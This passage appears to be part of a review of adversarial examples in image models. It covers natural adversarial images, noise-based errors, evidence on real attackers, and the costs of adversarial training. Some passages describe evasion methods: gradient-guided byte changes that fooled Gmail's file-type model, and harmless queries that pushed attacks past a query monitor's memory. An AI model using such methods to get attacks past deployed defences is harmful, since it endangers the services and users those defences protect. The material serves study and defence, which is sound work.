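In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to object detectors. They point out that an attacker using unaltered images needs neither the model's parameters nor control over pixel values. They ran the detector EfficientDet-D7 on about 1.9 million photographs and found 43,860 in which it made a mistake with over 80% confidence. Human annotators then removed photographs if the original label was wrong or the object was blurred, partly hidden or only a depiction. This left 7,934, about one in 240 of those searched. At that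 rate, a random sample of 500 photographs would have about an 88% chance of containing at least one.

The detector labelled a shark as an aeroplane and a coin as a clock. Sharks and coins are not among the 80 categories it was trained on, so this collection mixes the two kinds of error that ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O separate.

### Corruptions, shifts, wrong labels and strange poses

Random corruptions, such as noise, blur or artificial fog, alter the image but are not chosen to do the most harm, though they can still be very damaging. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an Inception v3 on noisy images. It correctly classified 57% of very noisy photographs, but only 10% of copies of those photographs saved as JPEG files, which look almost the same to a person.

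Distribution shift means that the images a model receives in use differ as a group from its training images, without anyone selecting individual failures. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that accuracy falls by less than 3.6% on ImageNetV2, a test set whose makers copied ImageNet's original collection process as closely as they could. ImageNet-A combines selection of failures with a large shift. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a common measure of the difference between two sets of images, is about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation set, compared with about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets.

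A mislabelled image can look like a model error when the model is right. Filtering for errors makes this problem much worse. Suppose 1% of the downloaded photographs have the wrong tag, and the model misclassifies 10% of the rest. If the model disagrees with every wrong tag, the share of wrong tags among the photographs that pass the filter is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.10} \approx 9\%$$

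This is why both teams checked their images by hand. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the images showed objects from several classes. Language models that process images were 5% to 6% more accurate with the new labels, which accept any valid class. Volkov and colleagues report that these problems carry over to test sets derived from ImageNet, including ImageNet-A.

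Unusual poses can occur naturally or be found by searching. Alcorn and colleagues rendered three-dimensional models of familiar objects in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) and looked for poses that classifiers got wrong. Engstrom and colleagues found that slightly rotating and shifting an ordinary picture could change the predicted label. The researchers controlled the transformation in both studies, so these examples are closer to ordinary attacks than to ImageNet-A. Similar failures also occur without a search. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers labelled different frames of one swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

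### Selection against a single model

One objection to ImageNet-A is that it tests how much a model resembles ResNet-50. The networks used to filter the photographs score zero by design. Another network could make just as many errors on the unfiltered photographs and still do well on the test if it misclassified different ones.

The results for other networks mostly refute this objection. If a second network misclassified 10% of the downloaded photographs, independently of ResNet-50, it would get about 90% of the filtered ones right. DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 each got less than 3% right, so they share nearly all of ResNet-50's errors on these photographs. The best network in the table, which uses no convolutions and has little in common with ResNet-50, still got only 28.2% right.

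Small differences in the ranking are harder to interpret, because a model may gain a few points just by being unlike the filter. The same bias affects Lau and colleagues' conclusion about detectors. On MSCOCO, the standard test for detectors, EfficientDet-D7 has a mean average precision of 53.4, compared with 21.2 for the older Faster R-CNN. On Natural Adversarial Objects, the scores are 13.6 and 13.5. Lau and colleagues infer that newer detectors are no more robust, but they chose the images from EfficientDet-D7's mistakes.

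Leaving that model out gives a fairer comparison, because the other two were not used to select the images. RetinaNet still fell from 39.2 to 11.1 and Mask R-CNN from 37.9 to 15.2. Some of the loss comes from objects outside the 80 categories. When those no longer counted as errors, the scores were 19.5 and 24.6, still far below normal.

### How much the background matters

Li, Li and colleagues (2021) objected in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that many objects in ImageNet-A are small, surrounded by clutter or in unusual places, such as a stingray on a beach. A classifier may therefore be labelling the wrong part of the picture.

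Researchers took 100 random images and mapped the regions that most influenced a ResNeXt-50 classifier's answers. In about 70% of the images the classifier got wrong, those regions did not overlap with the object. The researchers then tried two ways of directing models to the object. One used a detector to propose and label regions, and the other used rectangles that volunteers drew around the objects.

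| Classifier | Whole image | With a detector | Cropped by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 22.3% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 45.7% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 54.0% | 59.6% |

AdvProp is a training method that uses perturbed images as additional examples.

Cropping and resizing also enlarge the object, which could explain the gain. Li and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, whose accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2% on the enlarged crops. When they kept the objects at roughly their original size, accuracy rose to only 16.9%. They attribute about two-thirds of the gain to removing the background and the rest to size. This probably overstates the effect of the background, because the filter selected images that ResNet-50 got wrong, and almost any change would have corrected a few of them. For example, briefly retraining the network on larger images,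 with no cropping, raised its accuracy to 3.9%.

The background does not explain all of these errors. Li and colleagues made a second test set, ImageNet-A-Plus, in which the object fills a normal share of the picture. They removed photographs with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 recognised after cropping, which left 3,286. The best network classified 49.6% of these correctly, while two people who had practised on the 200 classes scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600.

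The human results also show a flaw in the selection. Both people had scored at least 90% on ordinary photographs before the test, so the pictures that fool models are harder for people too. Both failed to recognise the same 47 of the 600 pictures, so about 8% of the sample may not be adversarial examples in the sense used here. In ImageNet-A itself, Li and colleagues found 127 images that contained several of the classes or that their volunteers could not recognise even when told the label, and one picture labelled "ambulance" contained no ambulance.

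Detectors have almost the opposite problem, in that they largely ignore the background. Lau and colleagues cut out detected objects and placed them in six other scenes, including a forest and a road, and the detector's confidence barely changed. It also labelled a shark an "aeroplane" despite the surrounding water. When they swapped patches within the object until its shape was hardly recognisable, confidence fell only modestly. Adding a detector therefore reduces natural errors caused by distracting backgrounds, but not those caused by reliance on texture and small parts.

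### Errors in noise and the nearest error

Ford and colleagues argue that two other kinds of failure, errors on images with random noise and errors under small worst-case perturbations, have the same cause. If a model sometimes fails on noisy versions of an image, there must be a region around that image that the model misclassifies. In a space with thousands of dimensions, even a region that noise rarely reaches can be very close to the image.

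The argument is exact for a linear classifier, whose wrong answers all lie on the far side of a flat boundary. Let $d$ be the ℓ2 distance from an image to that boundary, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part also has standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate in noise is then

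$$\mu = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

If σ is 0.1 and the model fails on 1% of noisy copies, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise vector is much longer, typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that is 5.5, or 24 times the distance to the nearest error. For a 224 × 224 colour image it is 38.8, or 167 times. Tiny worst-case perturbations and occasional errors in heavy noise therefore reflect the same decision boundary.

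Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were close to the linear prediction, but the prediction was only approximate for individual images. In one CIFAR-10 example, the predicted distance to the nearest error of a given class was 0.081, and PGD found one at 0.159. In an ImageNet example, the predicted distance was 0.246, and PGD found an error at 0.189.

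The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality supports part of the claim for every possible model. It implies that if the error rate μ in Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. Making a model robust to small perturbations of noisy images therefore requires reducing its error rate in noise. The theorem applies only to distances from noisy images, so the evidence for the link on clean images is experimental.

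Training experiments gave further evidence. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also made the network more accurate in noise, and training on noisy images made it moderately more robust to small perturbations. Several defences that had only masked their gradients did not improve accuracy in noise, so measuring that accuracy is an easy way to check for such defences. In one exception, adversarial training made an MNIST network robust to small perturbations but no more accurate in noise. Ford and colleagues explain that this network was too far from linear for the argument to apply.

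The shared cause does not apply to all corruptions. At the most severe level of contrast loss, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55.3% accurate and the ordinary one 85.7%. The geometric argument also does not cover ImageNet-A, because its photographs are not slightly altered versions of images that the model gets right, so there is no starting point from which to measure $d$.

### Data, augmentation and adversarial training

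Most work on models' errors with unaltered images has gone into broader training data, better architectures and harder tests. Hendrycks and colleagues found that retraining on the failures themselves did not help. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, its accuracy on the remaining 20% stayed below 2%.

They also compared several kinds of data augmentation, which changes the training images to make them more varied:

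| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1.7% |
| Ordinary | 2.2% |
| Textures taken from paintings | 2.3% |
| AugMix, which blends several altered copies of an image | 3.8% |
| Cutout, which hides random regions | 4.4% |
| Mixup, which blends two images and their labels | 6.6% |
| CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another | 7.3% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, about 14 million images | 11.4% |

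Using about ten times as much labelled data added nine percentage points to accuracy. More data did not always help, as pretraining on a large collection of scenes left accuracy at 1.6%. Changing the architecture helped more in these tests, with Res2Net-152 reaching 22.4%.

Much larger gains came when models and datasets grew together. Li and colleagues cite an accuracy of 83.7% for EfficientNet-L2, which was trained on a huge number of additional images. That is close to estimated human accuracy, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the data and how much from the model's size. Li and colleagues also warn that images collected from the internet may come from the same sources as those in ImageNet-A.

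In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) audited 22 vision-language models. They tested some of them on ImageNet-A by having them match photographs with captions such as "a photo of a [class name]". Adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP scored 34.17%, far above the early ResNets but below ordinary CLIP. SigLIP 2, a newer family trained on image–text pairs, did best in nearly all the classification tests. Jia and colleagues suggest that its more varied training data may be responsible, though they did not isolate the effect of the data.

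An improvement on one hard test may not carry over to another. Basart tested models on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Combining AugMix with an augmentation method that uses neural networks to distort images cut the error rate by over ten percentage points. Pretraining on more images gave mixed results. Squeeze-and-Excitation, which lets a network reweight its features, raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 6.2% but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R.

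Training on noise also has mixed results. It raised the accuracy of Ford and colleagues' Inception v3 from 40.3% to 67.5% on images with Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% on images with fog.

Most of the evidence suggests that adversarial training against norm-bounded perturbations does not help with natural adversarial examples. In the ResNet-50 comparison, it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A by half a percentage point, or about 37 of the 7,500 images. This drop is small, and both networks misclassified nearly all the images. The CLIP result is more informative because those models started with much higher accuracy. Jia and colleagues found that adversarial fine-tuning also lowered the models' accuracy on photographs of objects with misleading words attached.

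AdvProp is the exception, since it raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 38.1% to 44.7%. It trains on both ordinary and perturbed images, whereas the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues uses only perturbed ones. Perturbed images can therefore add useful variety to the training data, even though making a model resist small perturbations has not made it better at recognising difficult photographs.

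## Do these attacks justify training against small perturbations?

The usual case for training models to resist small perturbations has four premises:

1. Some people gain when a model makes an error.
2. They can find small perturbations that cause errors without access to the model.
3. These perturbations still work after passing through a real sensor.
4. Training against worst-case small perturbations stops the attacks these people would use.

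If all four hold and the drawbacks are acceptable, anyone whose model is likely to be attacked should train it against small perturbations. The earlier sections mostly covered what attackers can do, but much of the dispute is about what they actually do, including whether they use small perturbations at all.

### What attackers do in practice

Spammers, fraudsters and malware authors profit when a filter makes a mistake, but it is less clear that they use adversarial perturbations to cause these mistakes. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers rely on simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example.

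Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, which imitate the pages of a real company to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades, such as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

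Both searches could have missed successful attacks. The company's data contained only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would omit adversarial examples strong enough to make the detector confidently wrong. An incident database lists only attacks that someone noticed and reported. In their conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

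A larger study also found mostly simple tricks. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested detectors on about 451,000 real phishing sites. These detectors compare a page or its logo with a list of known brands. Some phishers had removed the login form that a detector looks for, and others had recoloured the logo or left it out. One page spelled "facebook" in capitals and in a different font. The detectors also missed many sites that used no trick, because their lists were out of date. When the researchers added recent logos, the detection rate of one system, Phishpedia, rose from 74.5% to 88.0% for the brands on its list.

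But simple changes don't always work. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested 12 evasion attacks on phishing detectors and found that realistic attacks requiring little effort lowered performance by 3% to 10%. Some detectors showed no significant loss under the most realistic attacks.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. An attacker's working time can therefore matter as much as the number of queries, which most researchers studying query attacks try to reduce. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human labour.

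### When a perturbation is the easiest route

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) says the common explanation for why criminals rarely use gradients is that there is almost always an easier way to reach the same goal. It then describes an exception in Gmail.

Gmail first checks an attachment for the signatures of known malware, then identifies its file type and sends it to a scanner for that type. One of the models that identify the type, Magika, was open source, and Gmail ran it with the published parameters. Nasr and colleagues used its gradients to decide which bytes of a malicious file to change. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the file in 90% of cases, so Gmail might send a PDF to the scanner for Windows programs. This small model was much easier to fool than the specialised scanners behind it. With Gmail's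 permission, the researchers also got malware through the whole system as a proof of concept.

Google has since deployed a defended version of Magika. A well-resourced attacker has to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time, provided that Google keeps a small set of secrets. Nasr and colleagues wanted to make attacks hard enough that Magika was no longer the weakest part of the system, and they do not claim to have removed the weakness.

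The Gmail case shows that criminals could profit from adversarial perturbations, although researchers carried out the attack. It is weaker evidence that attackers can succeed without access to the model, because the original attack used Gmail's own parameters. The number of altered bytes has little to do with subtlety, because nobody looks at the bytes of an attachment. A file with 1,000 altered bytes serves a malware author as well as one with fewer if the program still runs.

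Kevin Eykholt, who led the work on stop-sign stickers, later criticised the field's threat models. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that reviewers let attack papers assume almost anything but expect defences to be nearly perfect. Its example is a published attack on software that detects improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse who has the detection model's parameters and knows at least 30% of a week's access requests, or about 24,700. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who worked all seven days would see about 140. A technician with enough access to supply the rest could probably bypass the detector altogether.

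The attacker's access also varies with the system. An image-labelling service has to answer its customers' queries, but a company has no reason to show outsiders what its intrusion detector has found. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this argument to detectors that monitor network traffic. It adds that the measured features of traffic depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change them independently, the way they could change pixels.

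Even a service that answers queries can monitor them for attacks. Eykholt and colleagues ran Square Attack on an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using Blacklight to look for similar queries. In 100 trials on each network, the attacker succeeded before Blacklight raised an alarm in 24 trials on the ordinary network and 13 on the adversarially trained one. This suggests that the two defences work well together, because a network that is harder to fool gives Blacklight more time to detect the attack. But Blacklight stored only the last 50 queries, and an attacker who sent more than 35 rounds of harmless queries between attack rounds succeeded almost every time.

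Attackers can therefore find small perturbations without access to the model for many public services and for models that resemble public ones. It is doubtful that they can do so for systems that give outsiders no feedback, and criminals seem to make little use of such attacks where they are possible.

### Cameras, compression and visible patterns

Many services compress uploaded images, which can undo a perturbation before a model processes them. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) used score-based attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 to make a classifier label cats as dogs. They then saved the results as JPEG files and counted an image as surviving if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05.

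| Attack | Images that survived compression |
|---|---|
| SimBA-DCT, which changes frequency patterns | 1.3% |
| SimBA, which changes single pixel values | 2.0% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% |
| ECLIPSE, which blurs its gradient estimates | 18.7% |

The two attacks that make coarser changes did best, much as one-step perturbations survived printing better than iterative ones. The test is strict, since an image could lose more than 0.05 and still be labelled a dog. The researchers also compressed the images only after each attack had finished. If the target service compresses every query itself, its answers already reflect the compression, so the attack keeps only changes that survive it.

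Some attackers avoid the sensor. Eykholt and colleagues describe two fraudsters in China who, in 2018, turned photographs of real people into lifelike moving faces. They fed these to a face-recognition app through a modified phone that bypassed its camera, and used the resulting identities to issue fake tax invoices. This was a real attack on a deployed model, but the fraudsters did not need small perturbations.

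Physical attacks work under some conditions, though they mostly failed on commercial cars. The perturbations that work best through a camera are visible stickers, patches and textures, which ordinary adversarial training does not teach a model to resist. Most of the evidence that attacks work on real sensors therefore cannot justify training against small perturbations, because it concerns larger ones.

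### How much freedom attackers have

Training against small perturbations would fit an attacker who has to keep every change imperceptible. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that faces such an attacker, and found no compelling example in 2018. They did find many attackers with other constraints:

| Attacker | What has to stay intact | What the attacker is free to do |
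|---|---|---|
| Pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match | Viewers can enjoy the match | Crop it, add a border or film a television screen |
| Harasser posting an intimate picture | The victim is recognisable | Make any other visible change |
| Spammer | The message is readable | Write the email or draw the image from scratch |
| Malware author | The program works | Rewrite or encrypt the code |
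| Banned visitor passing cameras and guards | The face looks real and mostly uncovered | Wear any convincing disguise |
| Thief with a stolen phone | Nothing | Show the phone's camera anything |

The familiar motivating examples are also weak. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can obscure the number plate with a spray. A forger who fools only the cheque-reading software still has to get past the bank teller who later compares the cheque with the transaction.

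Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can give an attacker deniability or delay discovery, but an attacker who cannot make an imperceptible change can settle for a visible one. Commercial vision-language models may provide a better example of a case where subtlety matters than those available in 2018. If an attacker publishes a picture hoping that others will give it to an AI system, obvious damage could put them off. Even this attacker only needs a picture that looks normal, and can choose which picture to start from.

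A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving an image sideways by one pixel is hardly visible, but it changes many pixel values, so it is a large perturbation under any of the usual norms. Two changes can also have the same ℓ2 length even though one is an unnoticeable shift in brightness and the other is obvious damage.

An attacker may only need to submit ordinary, unaltered inputs and hope for an error. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack". They collected examples from Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Users with no apparent expertise had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes this attack easier.

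Ian Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point in the same paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. Inputs produced by the fast gradient sign method are a tiny fraction of all possible images, yet an attacker can reliably find errors among them. He thought researchers should estimate how often attackers will appear and weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness accordingly.

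### What a robust model would guarantee

There is a simple reply to the objection that real attackers don't use gradients. Let $S(x)$ be the set of inputs an attacker can submit when starting from $x$, and suppose the model is right on all of them:

$$C(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

Whatever the attacker does, the final input $x^{adv}$ belongs to $S(x)$. Hence $C(x^{adv}) = y$, and the attack fails.

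The proof does not depend on how the attacker chose the input. Within the set, a lucky guess fails, and so does PGD or any other attack by someone who has the model's parameters. The proof also does not require the changes to be imperceptible. A single robust model would stop transfer, score-based and decision-based attacks within the set, whereas hiding scores or watching queries stops only some of them. Defenders therefore have a good reason to prefer robustness to secrecy where they can achieve it.

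The guarantee helps only if $S(x)$ contains the attack. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They left each digit and its immediate surroundings alone and changed the background pixels without limit. A person could still read every digit, but the network classified none of the images correctly. Drawing a single line across the image at a random angle also worked well, taking a median of six queries and no other access to the model.

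A larger norm limit would not solve this problem, because the images that a person would read as a seven do not form a norm ball of any kind. The altered images are so far from the originals that a limit large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits. A classifier that gave the original label to every image within that limit would therefore get some of them wrong.

The proof also assumes that the model is right on every input in the set, which is hard to establish. Gilmer and colleagues note that computing robustness to norm-bounded perturbations exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Researchers usually run attacks instead, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed that attacks can miss errors. AutoAttack reduces this risk but does not remove it. Certified defences avoid the problem for the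 sets their proofs cover.

Even if a model's robustness is measured correctly, an attacker can still choose which image to start from. If a model is robust on 52% of images, close to the figure for the adversarially trained network below, an attacker who can try five independent images has a 96% chance of succeeding with at least one.

### The price in accuracy and computation

Eykholt and colleagues measured the accuracy of their two CIFAR-10 networks, both of them ResNet-18s, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

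| Training | No attack | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.07% | 2.25% | 42.67% |
| Adversarial | 82.60% | 51.59% | 81.32% |

This is a small network trained for a demonstration, so the results illustrate the trade-off but are little guide to how well the best models do. Adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD by 49 percentage points and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points. The Square Attack column overstates the robustness of both networks. The same attack almost always fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Javeri and colleagues' tests, so this version probably used very few queries.

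Goodfellow's proposal turns these numbers into a break-even point. Suppose a share $q$ of all inputs comes from attackers who use PGD within this budget. If $a$ is the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs and $b$ the accuracy gained on attacked ones, the two networks are equally accurate overall when

$$q = \frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{10.47}{10.47 + 49.34} \approx 17.5\%$$

Few services can expect attackers to send more than a sixth of their inputs. But if an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point falls to about 0.2% of inputs. Adversarial training is therefore easier to justify when one successful attack would be a disaster than when attacks are a nuisance.

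The calculation assumes attackers who stay within the budget. Adversarial training helps an attacker who submits ordinary photographs instead. The ordinary network misclassifies 6.9% of them and the adversarially trained one 17.4%, so the attacker needs an average of about 6 photographs to get the first error, down from about 14.

A break-even point is also unreliable if the attack used to measure robustness is too weak. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce one for adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 defence. Based on results from a ten-step attack, the defence would be worth using if attackers sent at least 7.1% of inputs. A related defence, clean logit pairing, lost nearly all of its apparent robustness when PGD ran with many restarts. If the true gain $b$ is much smaller than the measured one, the break-even point is much higher.

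On ImageNet, DPAttack fooled an adversarially trained network on about a quarter of images, using only the network's output labels and perturbations no larger than those used in its training. An attacker with the network's parameters would probably do better.

Adversarial training with seven PGD steps also takes about eight times as much compute as ordinary training, which matters little for a small classifier. For a large model, it may cost more than other measures that would stop the same attackers, such as account limits or a second check on suspicious inputs.

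### Several norms and unforeseen attacks

A network that resists one kind of small perturbation may not resist another. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, withstood Square Attack under the ℓ∞ norm but not under the ℓ2 norm.

The linear example from the first section shows how this can happen. There, 150,528 weights of size 0.001 let an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 shift the score by 4.7. Now suppose that a second model puts the same total weight on only 1% of the pixel values, so that each of these has a weight of 0.1. The ℓ∞ attacker can still shift the score by 4.7, because the shift depends only on the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ2 attacker's shift is the budget times the ℓ2 length of the weights. With a budget of 5, this is

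$$5 \times 0.001 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 1.9 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 5 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{1{,}505} \approx 19.4$$

for the first and second model respectively. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations gives no reason to prefer one model to the other, yet an ℓ2 attacker can do ten times as much to the second.

A defender can train against several sets at once by extending the inner maximisation to all of them:

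$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \,\in\, S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_k} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

This requires running a separate attack for each set and training on whichever perturbation raises the loss most. With two norms and seven steps for each, training needs about 15 gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. The model also has to satisfy more constraints, so its accuracy on unaltered images may fall further. The training does help, but only to a limited extent, because the union of several norm balls still leaves out the altered backgrounds, patches and rotations.

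A defender can't specify in advance the changes that an unforeseen attack might make, and can only hope that training on some changes helps against others. The evidence for this is mixed. Training on rectangles, for example, helped against other visible shapes but gave face-recognition networks no protection against small perturbations. Robustness seems to carry over to changes that resemble those used in training, but often not to other changes.

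Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing for this by collecting families of changes that preserve what a picture shows, training on some families and testing on the rest. Such a test cannot prove security, since a determined attacker may find a worse change than any in the held-out families. It would still be more informative about unforeseen attacks than another measurement at the perturbation budget used in training.

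### Reasons that have nothing to do with security

The researchers who first studied small perturbations in deep networks mainly wanted to know why a model that does well on test images fails on images that look the same, rather than how to stop criminals. Searching for these failures within a small norm ball was convenient because they could assume that a tiny change wouldn't affect the correct label. They could therefore test a model on millions of new images without asking a person to label them.

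Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant small perturbations as a toy problem and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018, the best solutions trained models directly on the toy problem's measure of success and did not seem to carry over. Goodfellow still defends the work as basic research that may later be useful for security.

Another reason for robust training comes from the theory that classifiers rely on fragile patterns that people do not use. A model that has to resist small changes cannot rely on patterns that such changes reverse, so its errors might become more like a person's. The same theory partly explains why robust training lowers accuracy on ordinary images, where fragile patterns do help to predict the right label.

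If robust training helped models learn more about what pictures show, it should improve accuracy on difficult images that nobody has attacked. In the results from the previous section, adversarial training helped with random noise on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-A, AdvProp helped but standard adversarial training did not. The benefits outside security therefore depend on the method and the task, and someone who wants better accuracy on unusual photographs has more reason to start with broader data.

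Small perturbations are easier to justify as a test than as a training target. Carlini and colleagues argued that a model that fails on them will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks too. Even if this is right, a model that passes may still fail when someone changes the background. A defender can conclude from a failure that the model cannot withstand an attacker on its own, but can conclude from a pass only that attacks within the tested set will not work, and only as far as the measurement is reliable.

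### Which defence fits which attack

Adversarial training defends against transfer, score-based and decision-based attacks, as long as the perturbations stay within the size limit used in training. Defenders need other methods against physical and natural examples. The table lists what each attack depends on and the defence that removes or weakens it.

| Attack | What it depends on | Defence that addresses this | What can still get through |
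|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from public models | The target shares errors with models anyone can download | Training on examples from such models, or adversarial training | Larger changes; for the first defence, also attackers who query or obtain the model |
| Transfer from a surrogate trained on the target's answers | The service labels many inputs for the attacker | Query limits combined with adversarial training | Larger changes, and queries spread over many accounts |
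| Score-based | Returned scores show whether each small change helped | Hidden or misleading scores, query monitoring, adversarial training | Label-only attacks, unless the model itself is robust |
| Decision-based | The attacker can send many similar queries at little cost | Query monitoring, account suspensions, adversarial training | Attacks that need few queries or learn from rejections |
| Physical, in one small region | One region can decide the model's answer | Certified masking, or training on images with altered rectangles | Several patches, or a patch larger than expected |
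| Physical, over a whole object | The system relies on one camera or a few frames | Maps, other sensors and checks over time | Objects designed to fool several sensors, and errors that persist across frames |
| Natural | The model makes errors on ordinary inputs, and the attacker can choose among them | Broader training data, better models and limits on repeated attempts | Any error that remains and that the attacker can find |
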